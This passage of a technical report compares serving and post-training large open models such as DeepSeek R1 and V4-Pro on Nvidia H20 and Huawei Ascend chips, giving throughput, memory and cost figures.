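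Each prefill machine holds the whole model and splits every layer across its eight cards. Spreading prefill over several machines would often have broken Ant Group's limits on the time to first token, and single machines are easier to add or remove as demand changes. Decode runs on groups of two machines, and Ant Group matches each group with two prefill machines so that new requests don't have to queue, which makes 32 cards in all. This ratio fits the test load well. At 1,536 output tokens per request, two decode machines can finish about 7.4 requests per second, whose prompts together contain about 30,000 tokens, and two prefill machines can read 33,000 tokens per second.

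The company offers its internal users three levels of service, which differ mainly in how many requests share a card:

| Tier | Limit on time to first token | Limit on time per output token | Requests per card | Tokens per second, per card | Tokens per second, per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 2 s | 70 ms | 48 | 714 | 15 |
| Pro | 1.5 s | 50 ms | 32 | 675 | 21 |
| Max | 1 s | 30 ms | 12 | 423 | 35 |

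Going from 32 to 48 requests per card raises output by only 6% and slows each user down by almost 30%, because the larger load exceeds the H20's arithmetic limit of 37 tokens per expert. R1 sends each token to 8 of 256 experts, and in these two tiers speculative decoding gives each request two tokens in progress at a time. Across 16 cards, the average expert therefore gets 32 tokens at 32 requests per card and 48 tokens at 48 requests per card.

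The H20's limited compute also limits the benefit of speculative decoding. Longer drafts raised the speed from 43 to 52 tokens per second with one request per card, but lowered throughput from 675 to 554 with 32 requests per card, because the card used compute to check tokens that it then rejected.

Zhang and colleagues also tested how many cards should share the experts. With 8 requests per card, a group of 32 cards was faster than a group of 16, at 293 tokens per second per card compared with 278. Each card in the larger group holds fewer experts, so it has fewer weights to read. With 32 requests per card, the smaller group was faster, at 675 tokens per second per card compared with 585. About half of a 16-card group's expert traffic stays inside a machine, on NVLink, compared with a quarter in a 32-card group. The rest goes through the network cards, which provide only 25 gigabytes per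 second per GPU. A smaller group also limits how many users one broken card affects.

Several other changes made better use of the chip's arithmetic capacity. The H20's matrix instructions process rows in blocks of 64, so a small batch leaves much of each block empty. The engineers swapped the roles of the two matrices so they could use blocks of 32, which improved speed by about 8% at small batch sizes. Running attention in FP8 added 16.9% with 56 requests per card.

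Communication time is commonly hidden by splitting the batch in half and computing one half while sending the other. On the H20 this helps only at batches of 64 or 128 requests per card, which are too slow for Ant Group's limits. The engineers instead kept the batch whole and sent each finished block of an expert's results while the card computed the next. This raised throughput by 8% to 10% with 20 to 56 requests per card.

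### Fitting DeepSeek-V4-Pro

In August 2026, LMSYS published work by Ant Group and SGLang engineers on serving DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has more than twice as many parameters as R1. Its files total 865 gigabytes, which is too large for the memory of a machine with eight 96-gigabyte H20s (768 gigabytes) but fits in that of one with eight 141-gigabyte H20s (1,128 gigabytes).

The engineers used the cards with less memory for prefill, on at least two machines, and the cards with more memory for decode. Extra memory is more useful in decode because a decode machine must keep the KV cache of every active request until the answer is complete, while a prefill machine can pass on a request's cache when it finishes reading the prompt.

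The H20 has no circuits for four-bit arithmetic, so a program called Humming keeps the experts' weights in FP4 in memory and multiplies them by FP8 inputs on the card's FP8 circuits. On two decode machines, storing the weights in FP4 rather than FP8 raised the number of tokens each card could cache from 1.1 million to 4.9 million. Storing part of the attention state more compactly raised it to 11 million without slowing generation.

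Accuracy seems unaffected. V4-Pro solved 95.5% of 1,000 school mathematics problems in this setup. The test is too easy to reveal small losses, but DeepSeek trained V4-Pro with these formats, so there is little reason to expect any.

### Reading long prompts

For prefill, the system cuts a prompt into chunks and passes them through two or four machines, each holding some of the model's layers. Four machines work well only when there are enough chunks to keep them all busy.

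| Prompt length (tokens) | Time to first token, two machines | Time to first token, four machines |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 0.57 s | 0.69 s |
| 32,768 | 2.5 s | 3.1 s |
| 131,072 | 8.0 s | 5.9 s |
| 262,144 | 15.5 s | 10.3 s |
| 1,048,576 | 79.2 s | 43.7 s |

Reading a million tokens in 43.7 seconds takes 32 cards. The highest rate per machine was 8,450 tokens per second, reached with two machines and a prompt of 262,144 tokens. At 98 billion operations per token, that is about 35% of the cards' peak FP8 speed. The true share is somewhat higher because the 98 billion excludes the attention operations that grow with text length.

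Within each machine, every card handles part of the prompt during attention and then a slice of every expert. Placing whole experts on different cards would send less data, but real prompts use some experts much more than others, so the other cards would have to wait for those holding the popular experts. Slicing the experts gives every card the same amount of work, and the H20's fast NVLink can carry the extra traffic.

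The engineers also recorded how tokens from real prompts were distributed among the 384 experts and tuned the matrix calculations for the most common cases. This cut the time to first token by 11% for prompts of 32,768 tokens on four machines. All their prefill changes together raised throughput by an average of 32% on four machines and 37% on two.

### Fast answers for a few users

Without speculative decoding, two decode machines generated about 38 tokens per second for a single request. The engineers then added DSpark, which LMSYS's *DSpark in SGLang* (2026) describes. Its draft model proposes a block of tokens at once and estimates how likely each is to be right, so the large model can skip checking the doubtful ones. With DSpark, the same machines reached 150 to 174 tokens per second.

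A single machine was faster still, at 183 to 271 tokens per second depending on prompt length, because it doesn't have to exchange data with a second one. But the model leaves it little free memory, so it can hold only one request with a million-token prompt. Two machines can hold 4 such requests, or 16 with prompts a quarter as long, so the engineers recommend two for a real service.

With 16 users, each request on the two-machine system got about 69 tokens per second with short prompts and about 56 with prompts of 262,144 tokens. A company could therefore use 16 cards for decode and 16 for prefill to give a small team long-context access to V4-Pro, at several times the speed of the gaming-card systems.

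### Serving many users

For high throughput, the engineers gave each card its own requests and spread the experts over 16 or 32 cards. With 16 requests per card and prompts of 4,096 tokens, the 16-card group generated 4,670 tokens per second per machine, or 36.5 per request. With 32 requests per card, each machine generated about 6,080 tokens per second, but only 24 per request.

In 2025, Max-tier users at Ant Group got a similar speed from R1 while each card generated 423 tokens per second. Each card in the V4-Pro system generated 584, even though V4-Pro uses a third more parameters per token. Four-bit weights, faster memory and better speculative decoding probably all contributed to the increase.

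LMSYS reports that successive software versions raised throughput from 320 to 703 tokens per second per card on 32 cards with 32 requests each. The biggest single gain in the tests, 44%, came from merging two steps of the expert calculation so that the card no longer wrote an intermediate result to memory and read it back. Another 22.8% came from reading the draft model's vocabulary weights once for all requests instead of once for each. Placing experts according to measured traffic, with extra copies of the popular ones, added 13.5%.

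As with R1, the 16-card group did better than the 32-card group at these loads, by 3.6% to 20% per card. Network bandwidth may explain the difference. By the rule in *DeepSeek-V4*, an H20 running V4-Pro's experts at full FP8 speed needs about 48 gigabytes per second of link bandwidth. About 24 of those gigabytes have to cross the network in a 16-card group, and 36 in a 32-card group. The network can carry only 25 gigabytes per second if these machines have the same network cards as the R1 deployment. The 32-card group is still useful for long documents because the weights take up less of each card's memory, so each card can hold four requests of a million tokens each instead of two.

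### How a 45.6-fold gap shrank to 1.42

The best rate for a single request on eight H20s was 271 tokens per second, compared with 383.7 on the B300. The B300's peak arithmetic speed in FP4 is 45.6 times the H20's in FP8.

Arithmetic takes very little of the time when there is only one request. If the large model checks seven tokens in one pass, it performs about 0.7 trillion operations, which eight H20s could do in 0.3 milliseconds at peak speed. Reading the weights takes one to three milliseconds at the eight cards' combined 38 terabytes per second, because one token needs about 37 gigabytes of weights and seven tokens need up to 110 gigabytes if they all go to different experts.

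The whole pass probably took about 17 milliseconds. On two machines, speculative decoding made generation about 4.5 times as fast, which suggests that each pass produced roughly 4.5 tokens. At 271 tokens per second, that takes 16.6 milliseconds. Most of that time must have gone to starting operations, exchanging results between cards in each of the 61 layers, and running the draft model.

Infinitely fast arithmetic would therefore have saved a fraction of a millisecond, or perhaps two or three milliseconds if the H20s ran at a tenth of their peak. The B300's result comes from a separate test, so much of its 42% lead may be due to faster links and different software.

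The B300 has a much larger advantage in prefill. In FP8, the format that V4-Pro's experts effectively use, its peak speed is about 15 times the H20's. At the same share of peak speed, one machine with eight B300s could process the million-token prompt in about 12 seconds, compared with 43.7 seconds for four machines with 32 H20s in total.

The gap is also large with many users. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 1.6T · Speculative Decoding* lists 5,266 tokens per second per B300 when each user gets 38 tokens per second. An H20 produced 584 at nearly the same speed per user, so the B300 was about nine times as fast. The comparison is rough because the prompts differed and the B300 figure may include input tokens.

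Without speculative decoding, the B300's rate fell to 988, so much of its lead seems to come from having enough spare computing capacity to check drafts for many users at once. The H20 reaches its computing limit much sooner, at about 18 tokens per expert for weights stored in four bits. With 256 requests on 16 cards and seven tokens to check for each, the average expert gets 28.

Newer models may suit the H20 better. At 511 gigabytes, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fits on one machine with eight 96-gigabyte H20s and leaves about 250 gigabytes for the KV cache and working memory. The model needs about a sixth as much arithmetic as V4-Pro in prefill, where the H20 is weakest. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports that the base model matches V4-Pro's overall but scored 45.2 on a long-context test, compared with 51.5 for V4-Pro.

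### Fine-tuning V4-Pro on H20s

Training processes many tokens at a time, as prefill does, so it also depends on arithmetic speed. At six operations per active parameter and token, and assuming that training uses 30% of peak speed (a figure borrowed from post-training on Huawei's chips), one H20 can train V4-Pro at this rate:

0.30 × 148 trillion ÷ (6 × 49 billion) ≈ 151 tokens per second

An H800 with the same utilisation would reach about 1,010.

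Full-parameter post-training needs 25.6 terabytes, not counting working memory. That would fill 267 H20s with 96 gigabytes each, or 182 of the 141-gigabyte version. DeepSeek's Muon optimiser would reduce the number of 96-gigabyte cards to about 200.

LoRA takes four operations instead of six, and two machines with 16 H20s in total are enough for it. Their 1.5 terabytes of memory hold the four-bit weights and leave a good deal of working memory. The table shows what each setup could do with V4-Pro at 30% utilisation.

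| Method | H20s | Tokens per second | 5 million tokens | 1 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 16 | 3,600 | 23 minutes | 3.2 days |
| Full-parameter | 272 | 41,000 | 2 minutes | 6.8 hours |

Even if these estimates are several times too optimistic, a group with a few hundred H20s could retrain every weight of V4-Pro on a billion tokens within days. The KTransformers system on two gaming cards would need 287 days to train only small adapters for the smaller DeepSeek-V3. But training V4-Pro from scratch on its 33 trillion tokens would take about 25 years at 41,000 tokens per second.

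The main risk to these estimates is poor scaling across cards. *AReaL-Hex* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compared H20s and H800s on models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters and found that five H20s could not match one H800 in training. It attributed this to the difficulty of using many cards together. By specification, five H20s have only three-quarters of an H800's BF16 speed, so some shortfall was inevitable.

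Their cost figures show that scaling was also a problem. Training cost 3.12 times as much per token on H20s, even though an H800 cost 2.85 times as much to rent as an H20. Each H800 must therefore have trained about 8.9 times as fast as an H20, although its peak arithmetic speed is only 6.7 times as high. The H20s used about a quarter less of their peak speed than the H800s did. If an H800 cluster reached 40% utilisation, an H20 cluster would reach about 30%, so the assumption for V4-Pro is reasonable but leaves little margin for a model of its size.

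### Ant Group's Ling models

Ant Group has also trained a large model, Ling-Plus, from scratch, partly on weaker chips. The model has 290 billion total and 28.8 billion active parameters. *Every FLOP Counts* (Ling Team, 2025) describes its training on 9 trillion tokens with five types of accelerator, identified only by letter. Device E has 147 teraFLOP/s, 96 gigabytes of memory and support for FP8, so it is almost certainly the H20. Device D matches the H100 and H800.

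Training on a trillion tokens would have cost about 6.35 million yuan on device D and cost 5.08 million on a lower-grade system, a saving of 20%. Device E was probably not the main source of that saving. Although it cost 5.64 yuan per hour, compared with 27.5 for device D, it was about 38% more expensive per unit of peak compute. Device A offered 370 teraFLOP/s for 7 yuan per hour, by far the best value of the five. It was also the most widely available, while device E was the least.

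Ling-Plus therefore shows that a company can train a model of this size without relying only on top-grade chips, but it is weak evidence for training on H20s. Small differences in rounding between the mixed chip types also added up over long runs and could noticeably change the result, so the team had to check that the basic operations gave matching results on every type.

Device E was much better suited to serving the finished model. Eight of these cards generated 6,569 tokens per second with an FP8 version of Ling-Plus, using Ant Group's own program for jobs where no user is waiting. With the standard program, vLLM, the same cards generated 2,742.

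### Splitting reinforcement learning between H20s and H800s

For reinforcement learning, a company with both H20s and H800s can generate answers on the H20s, since memory bandwidth often limits generation speed, and update the weights on the H800s, since arithmetic throughput limits how fast updates run.

Yan and colleagues found that H20s generated tokens at 37% of the cost of H800s. Given the rental prices, each H20 must have generated tokens nearly as fast as an H800. They then compared three clusters that cost about the same per hour: 32 H800s, 88 H20s, and 24 of each. The mixed cluster finished the work 1.49 to 2.67 times as fast as the other two.

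The two groups of chips don't need to be in the same place. *StreamRL* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) generated answers with a 7-billion-parameter model on 32 H20s in one data centre and updated the weights on H800s in another. The link between them carried 80 gigabits per second. Throughput per unit of hardware cost was 1.23 to 1.31 times that of a system using only H800s in one data centre.

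Such a slow link is enough because only finished answers and updated weights have to cross it. Even for a 72-billion-parameter model, sending the weights took under 2% of each round. V4-Pro's 865 gigabytes would take about a minute and a half to send.

Splitting the work leaves the H800s idle while the H20s generate answers, and the H20s idle while the H800s train. To reduce this idle time, StreamRL sends each answer to the trainer as soon as it is finished, and can let the H20s generate with weights one version behind the newest. In a test with a 32-billion-parameter model, the average score rose about as fast as with strictly alternating training.

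*RollMux* (Wu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) kept the strict alternation between generation and training but filled the gaps with a second job, so one model generates on the H20s while another trains on the H800s. They published the finished system as *Weave* (2026). Using two weeks of job records from an Alibaba cluster, they reran 200 jobs with models of 3 to 32 billion parameters on up to 328 H20s and 328 H800s.

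| Setup | Cost per hour | Peak number of H800s | Peak number of H20s |
|---|---|---|---|
| H800s only | $710 | 328 | 0 |
| Simple split | $940 | 328 | 328 |
| Weave | $510 | 152 | 216 |

The simple split cost more than using H800s alone, because idle time cost more than the cheaper chips saved. With better scheduling, adding H20s cut the number of H800s needed for the same work by more than half, which helps a company that can't buy more of the faster H800s.

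The case for generating everything on H20s is weaker for agents, because they process a lot of input. *RollArt* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared six H20s with two H800s, which cost about the same. On mathematics problems with long answers and few steps, the H20s took 49% to 79% as long as the H800s. On a game with many short turns, the H800s were faster, taking as little as 53% as long as the H20s, because the model had to process a growing history repeatedly.

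In a larger test with a mix of agent tasks, 208 H20s generated answers more slowly than 72 H800s, which cost about the same. The best setup combined 64 H800s with 24 H20s and sent each task to the chip that suited it. Alibaba has since used the system to train an MoE model with hundreds of billions of parameters for its coding product Qoder, in a week-long run on more than 3,000 GPUs. Five GPUs generated answers for every one that updated weights. It is unclear how many of the GPUs were H20s.

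The same approach can include Chinese chips. In *Reshaping Rollout Workloads for Asynchronous RL Post-Training on Heterogeneous Accelerators*, Li, Nie and colleagues (2026) spread generation over H800s and two cheaper accelerators. Moving unfinished answers between the chips raised throughput by up to 48%.

H20s alone might be enough to fine-tune even V4-Pro with LoRA. LMSYS's run on Kimi K3 generated up to about 262,000 tokens in each of its 60 steps. At the measured serving speeds, 16 H20s with 141 gigabytes each could generate that many tokens with V4-Pro in about 70 seconds. Another 16 could update the adapters in about the same time at 30% utilisation, so 60 steps would take around two and a half hours.

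A real run would take longer. LMSYS needed 12 minutes per step with K3 on 64 much faster GB300s, so overheads must have taken most of that time. But even if the H20 estimate is ten times too low, 32 H20s would finish in about a day.

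## Serving open models on Huawei Ascend chips

Huawei's Ascend 910C has about five times the arithmetic speed of an H20, and a buyer in China needs no American licence for it. A single 910C is slower than an H100, so Huawei connects 384 of them in a system called CloudMatrix384, with links fast enough for software to use the chips as one large pool. The newer Ascend 950DT now handles part of DeepSeek's traffic. Its output is a little over a third of that of a rival card, probably Nvidia's B200.

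### The chips and the 384-chip system

*Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the 910C as two processor dies in one package, each with its own 64 gigabytes of memory. Its results imply a peak of about 1,500 trillion INT8 operations per second. The 950DT figures below are Huawei's specifications, as given in 快科技's *Kimi K3也为国产AI芯片优化* (2026).

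| | Ascend 910C | Ascend 950DT | H20 | H800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-bit arithmetic (trillion operations/s) | about 1,500 | about 1,000 | 296 | 1,979 |
| Formats below 16 bits | INT8 | FP8, FP4 | INT8, FP8 | INT8, FP8 |
| Memory (GB) | 128 | 144 | 96 or 141 | 80 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 3.2 | 4.0 | 4.0 or 4.8 | 3.35 |
| Most chips on one fast network | 384 | 8,192 | 8 | 8 |

The 950DT is slower at eight-bit arithmetic than the 910C, but it can calculate in FP8 and FP4, the formats of DeepSeek-V4's published weights. Huawei also makes the 950PR, which has the same processor with cheaper memory and is meant for prefill and recommender systems.

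A CloudMatrix384 has 48 servers, each with eight 910Cs and four CPUs. The servers fill twelve racks, and another four racks hold only network switches. A die can read another die's memory at 167 gigabytes per second within a server and 164 between servers, while the delay rises from 1.2 to 1.9 microseconds. Because bandwidth barely drops between servers, a model can spread over hundreds of chips. Ant Group's H20s each had only 25 gigabytes per second between machines.

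The whole system has 49 terabytes of fast memory, enough for 56 copies of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's published files.

### How CloudMatrix384 serves DeepSeek-R1

Huawei and the cloud company SiliconFlow built a serving system for DeepSeek-R1 and tested it on 256 of the 384 chips. It divides the work among three pools:

- Six prefill groups of 16 chips each read the prompts.
- One decode group of 160 chips writes the answers.
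- The ordinary memory of all 32 servers stores KV caches from earlier requests, along with copies of the model.

The decode group has 320 dies, and each die holds one expert. For each layer, 256 dies hold R1's routed experts, 32 hold copies of its single shared expert, and 32 hold spare copies of busy routed experts. With 96 requests per chip and two tokens in progress for each request, a routed expert averages about 960 tokens per pass, so each weight read is used for hundreds of tokens.

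Such a wide spread only works if tokens can reach their experts quickly. The usual transfer engine on the 910C is slow to start, so the engineers had the chip's small vector cores write directly into the memory of other chips. The system also converts each token's numbers to INT8 before sending them, cutting the message from 14 to 7.5 kilobytes. Each die reserves 645 megabytes for incoming data, so it never has to stop to allocate memory.

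These links reduce the benefit of a common optimisation, which splits the batch in half to hide communication time. On the 910C, it raised decode throughput by only 6% to 9%. The SGLang team reported a 35% gain from the same method on H100s, where communication takes a larger share of the time. In prefill, the gain on the 910C was still 23% to 31%.

The shared cache helps when a request begins with text the system has already processed, such as the earlier turns of a conversation. When 90% of the prompt was cached, prefill throughput was 2.28 times as high as without caching. Every chip can fetch any cached text at about the same speed, so the scheduler can send a request to whichever chip is free. On systems with slower networks, the scheduler would have to find the machine that holds the right cache.

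DeepSeek published R1 in FP8, but the 910C has no FP8 circuits, so the team converted the model to INT8. On 16 benchmarks of English, Chinese, mathematics and coding, the INT8 version scored lower than DeepSeek's own service on eleven and higher on five. The largest drop, on a test of factual questions in Chinese, was 0.73 percentage points, which could easily be chance.

### The claimed lead over the H100 and H800

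Zuo and colleagues measured 5,655 prefill tokens per second per chip. They also report a rate of 6,688, which assumes that every expert gets an equal share of the work. In decode, each chip generated 1,943 tokens per second, with a time per output token of just under 50 milliseconds.

| DeepSeek-R1, per chip | 910C | H100 with SGLang | H800, DeepSeek's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill, ordinary load (tokens/s) | 5,655 | 6,288 | – |
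| Prefill, ideal or near-ideal balance (tokens/s) | 6,688 | 7,417 | 7,839 |
| Decode (tokens/s) | 1,943 | 2,172 | 2,325 |
| Prefill per teraFLOP/s of peak speed | 4.45 | 3.75 | 3.96 |
| Decode per teraFLOP/s of peak speed | 1.29 | 1.10 | 1.17 |

The paper bases its claim of higher efficiency than the Nvidia systems on the last two rows, which divide throughput by the chip's peak arithmetic speed. This ratio fairly measures how well the software uses the arithmetic units. But a 910C has about three-quarters of the Nvidia chips' peak speed, so its actual throughput was 10% to 15% lower in prefill and 11% to 16% lower in decode. Dividing the decode rates by memory bandwidth instead would also put the 910C last.

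In the decode tests, the Nvidia systems ran 128 requests per chip and the 910C ran 96, which favours Nvidia on throughput. In its live service, DeepSeek got 1,850 tokens per second from each H800, slightly less than the 910C produced in Huawei's controlled test. The decode figures for the 910C and H100 are both based on the assumption that the model accepts 70% of the tokens proposed by speculative decoding. Even with these uncertainties, the 910C is much closer in speed to the H100 than to the H20. It was about 2.7 times as fast as Ant Group's H20s in both phases.

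Faster answers cost throughput, as they do on other chips:

| Limit on time per output token | Requests per chip | Tokens per second, per chip | Tokens per second, per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 ms | 96 | 1,943 | 20 |
| 30 ms | 24 | 974 | 41 |
| 15 ms | 8 | 538 | 67 |

All three rows use prompts of 4,096 tokens. With prompts and answers of 1,024 tokens each, a chip had room for 128 requests and generated 2,733 tokens per second.

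### Huawei's commercial service

Huawei Cloud runs DeepSeek, Kimi, GLM, Qwen and MiniMax models for paying customers on CloudMatrix384. *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025), by Huawei engineers, describes the serving system, xDeepServe. Its best result with DeepSeek was 2,400 tokens per second per chip at 50 milliseconds per token. That test used prompts and answers of about 2,000 tokens each, ran no prefill during decode, and benefited from a 90% acceptance rate in speculative decoding.

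The same report's figures from a production workload are a better guide to the performance customers get. A group of 128 chips handled prompts averaging 13,000 tokens and answers averaging 2,100. Users waited 0.9 seconds for the first token and then received about 29 tokens per second. Very long prompts can take up to 30 minutes, so Huawei runs them on separate hardware to avoid delaying other users.

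Prefill in this service also runs on the older 910B, while decode needs the fast links of CloudMatrix384. Huawei has tried splitting the model further, with attention on 480 dies and experts on 288. The split model reached 2,400 tokens per second per chip, the same as the simpler arrangement. *ASAP* (2026) applies a similar split to prefill for DeepSeek-V3.2 on 32 devices. That system limits each device to sequences of about 8,000 tokens because memory is tight.

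Spreading a model over hundreds of dies also lets one fault stop all of them. In Huawei's first version, any chip failure required restarting the whole group. Now, after a brief network fault, all the dies repeat the last step. If part of a chip's memory fails, the software stops using that part, and only the requests stored there are lost.

### DeepSeek-V4 and the wait for the Ascend 950

Huawei supported DeepSeek-V4 on the day of its release in April 2026. Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026) examined the model on the 950DT from that day and explain that DeepSeek designed V4 partly for inference on Ascend. But DeepSeek warned that it could offer only limited V4-Pro throughput until Ascend 950 systems shipped in volume.

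The 910C is poorly suited to V4 because it does not support FP4 or FP8 arithmetic. The INT8 version of V4-Flash takes about 300 gigabytes, roughly twice the size of the published files. V4-Pro in INT8 would take about 1.6 terabytes and need thirteen 910Cs just to hold the weights, while the original files fit on seven 950DTs.

SGLang's documentation includes tested settings for V4-Flash in INT8 on 16 cards of the A3 series, the server line that uses the 910C. With prompts of 8,000 tokens, users get a token every 50 milliseconds. The documentation also lists settings for the older DeepSeek-V3.2 on 32 cards, where users get a token every 26 milliseconds with prompts of 128,000 tokens. An organisation therefore doesn't need a 384-chip system to run these models.

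In July, 快科技 reported that deployment of the 950DT was only beginning in China. DeepSeek released Ascend versions of its main computing libraries on 30 September. These cover matrix multiplication, attention and communication between experts, among other functions, according to *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026). *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports that most of the model's layers run as only 15 separate operations in prefill and 11 in decode, which limits how many operations need porting.

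DeepSeek followed with its serving program, DeepInfer, and on 1 December with the code it uses in production on the 950DT. The code has a permissive Apache 2.0 licence and supports Nvidia's Blackwell chips too, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). The hardware DeepSeek was waiting for has thus arrived in large enough numbers to serve customers. By then, however, DeepSeek was sending V4-Pro requests to V4.1-Flash, and its published Ascend speeds are for that smaller model.

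### DeepSeek's measured speeds on the 950DT

The December figures come from two hours of live V4.1-Flash traffic. 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026) gives an average prompt length of 98,440 tokens, a median time to first token of 277 milliseconds, and 137.9 tokens per second for each request. That rate is faster than most people would get from a closed model, and nearly five times the rate in Huawei's production example, which used larger models.

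Caching is much of the reason the wait is short. DeepSeek had already processed 97.2% of the input in earlier requests, so the average prompt contained only about 2,800 new tokens. At full load, each prefill card could process 26,030 new tokens per second, or about nine such prompts. Without caching, one card would need 3.8 seconds to process an average prompt.

To achieve this, DeepSeek uses a file system of about 100 pebibytes that keeps caches for three days for agents and seven days for chatbots, according to *DeepSeek全面开源推理框架* (卜). A small organisation could save its own users' caches on ordinary drives, but would probably have fewer repeated prompts.

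DeepSeek compared the 950DT with an unnamed rival card. 赵 (2026) says in *DeepSeek揭秘！昇腾每卡每小时挣118元* that it is probably a B200 or GB200, partly because DeepSeek's code requires those Nvidia chips. The prefill comparison below comes from *DeepSeek开源华为昇腾推理代码，单卡每小时收入118元，国产算力大模型全链条跑通* (大G看科技, 2026). The attention speeds come from separate tests of DeepSeek's library on an Ascend 950 and a B200.

| | Ascend 950 | Rival card | Ascend's share |
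|---|---|---|---|
| New prompt tokens per second | 26,000 | 78,000 | 33% |
| Attention in prefill (teraFLOP/s) | 425 | 1,350 | 31% |
| Attention in decode (teraFLOP/s) | 372 | 1,024 | 36% |
| Revenue per card and hour (yuan) | 117.9 | 318.1 | 37% |

If DeepSeek applied the same prices to both cards, the revenue row measures total work, with each kind of token weighted by its price. It assumes 80% load and off-peak prices, and two hours on one type of machine may not be typical. But four different comparisons gave results between 31% and 37%, which is reasonably good evidence that a 950DT does about a third of the work of a B200.

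The gap widens as the cards get busier. 钛媒体's *硬件差 5.7 倍，实测只差 2.7 倍* reports a gap of 7% with 8 users and 64% with 256. 中财网's *DeepSeek昇腾推理规模化落地 国产AI算力商业化提速* (2026) similarly reports 332 tokens per second for a single request at low load, or 94% of the rival's speed. The gap between the H20 and the B300 also widened with load.

DeepSeek's software seems to use the 950DT well. V4.1-Flash has 8 billion active parameters in prefill, so processing 26,030 prompt tokens per second takes at least 416 teraFLOP/s. That is about 43% of the chip's specified FP8 speed, compared with about 35% for V4-Pro on H20s. If V4-Pro reached the same utilisation on a 950DT, it should process about 4,200 prompt tokens per second, four times the best rate per card in the H20 tests. This is only an estimate, since V4-Pro puts a heavier load on the links and memory.

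Two other comparisons are weaker. *MiniMax says its M4 model on Huawei’s Ascend 950DT matches rivals* (Downing, 2026) reports 1,589 tokens per second per chip, equal to competing models on Nvidia's GB300. MiniMax compared different models, so M4's efficiency could explain the whole result. 快科技 relays a calculation in which a 950DT beats a B300 on tokens per watt with Kimi K3, but it was made from the chips' specifications, without running the model.

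### What an outside team had to repair

Huawei and DeepSeek have hundreds of engineers who know the hardware. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (Yu, 2026) describes a university researcher's experience using 16 Ascend 910 devices, with 64 gigabytes each, to run V4-Flash. One job was to grade answers from twenty other models, with tens of thousands of prompts for each, and the other was to run a version of V4-Flash that could also read images.

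Getting both jobs to work took twelve changes to vLLM-Ascend, the version of vLLM for Huawei's chips. Many of the faults appeared only in combinations of features that nobody seemed to have tested, such as image input on a model split into pipeline stages. The most dangerous fault gave wrong answers without an error message, because the software merged several separate streams of numbers while passing intermediate results from the first group of devices to the second.

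Under sustained load, the devices sometimes crashed with memory-address errors that the serving program could not diagnose. Yu ran a separate program that checked the server every 30 seconds and restarted it when necessary. The most reliable setup also ran without speculative decoding, which accounts for much of the speed of DeepSeek's and Huawei's own systems.

Throughput peaked at about four simultaneous streams of requests and fell with six. Dozens of requests were waiting when there were six streams, so each stream must have sent many at once. The peak at four streams therefore does not mean the system could serve only four people. The software allowed batches of up to 128 requests but used them far less effectively than Huawei's engineers did on CloudMatrix384.

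Both jobs eventually gave correct results. The image model scored 57.8% on MMMU, a test of university-level questions with pictures, and matched or exceeded its reference version. Yu concludes that engineering work costs more than the hardware. The study used a version of vLLM-Ascend that predates DeepSeek's own Ascend code. That code should spare later users some of this work on the 950, but it will probably help 910C owners less, because DeepSeek's September libraries target the newer chip.

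### How many chips Huawei can make

Ascend chips are good enough to serve the strongest open models, but Huawei cannot make as many as Chinese companies want. Estimates of its output vary widely. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. In September 2025, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output. However, Huawei has since moved its newest systems to the 950.

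Manufacturing is one limit on Ascend chips. 快科技 puts the 950DT's production process two generations behind the B300's, so Huawei needs more silicon for the same arithmetic speed. Shan and Patel report that only a fraction of the processor dies and memory stacks meet their intended specification. Huawei sells the rest in many versions, pairing weaker processors with weaker memory. The 950PR they tested had 28 cores for matrix arithmetic and 128 GiB of memory.

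The same problem may appear in DeepSeek's own figures. According to 赵, DeepSeek's attention library reaches 98.5% of the chip's peak in prefill and 86.1% in decode. Both percentages imply a peak of about 432 teraFLOP/s. If the chip runs FP8 at twice that speed, as most chips do, it reaches 864 teraFLOP/s, 12% below the specification. Having some cores switched off would explain the difference.

Memory is the other limit because the export rules also cover high-bandwidth memory, so Huawei developed its own types for the 950 series. Using the 950PR's cheaper memory for prefill leaves the better memory for decode. MiniMax's M4 works around the shortage in software by moving part of the KV cache to solid-state drives.

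Huawei's approach also uses a lot of electricity. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that a CloudMatrix384 draws about 559 kilowatts, nearly four times as much as Nvidia's rack of 72 GB200 chips. Shan and Patel's 950PR drew 203 watts when idle.

These limits matter most to companies that serve the public or train new models. The complete R1 system, with prefill and decode, used 256 chips and generated about 311,000 tokens per second. An annual output of 200,000 chips would supply about 780 such systems. A single company or government agency running an open model needs far fewer chips, perhaps 16 to 32. A shortage may raise its costs or delay delivery, but is unlikely to prevent it from running the model.

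Other Chinese chips add to this supply. Moore Threads and SiliconFlow reported in December 2025 that one MTT S5000 card running DeepSeek-V3 processed more than 4,000 input tokens per second (prefill) and generated more than 1,000 (decode). Those rates are about 70% of the prefill rate and half the decode rate measured on the 910C with R1, which has the same architecture as V3.

Users outside China may soon be able to use Ascend chips without buying them. TechNode reported on 1 December that Huawei Cloud was bringing its Ascend 950 computing service to overseas markets. Customers of the service could face the same legal risk as with the 910 series if Huawei made the 950 with American technology.

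## Post-training DeepSeek-V4-Pro on Huawei Ascend chips

In 2026 a research team in Shenzhen retrained all 1.6 trillion weights of DeepSeek-V4-Pro on Huawei's 910C chips. Training reached 34% of the chips' peak arithmetic speed, and the model's average score on planning problems rose from 70.2% to 77.3%. This is one of the first documented cases of full-parameter post-training on Chinese hardware for such a large model. The task may not have needed a model of that size, because the much smaller V4-Flash scored slightly higher after the same kind of training.

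### Who ran it, and on how many chips

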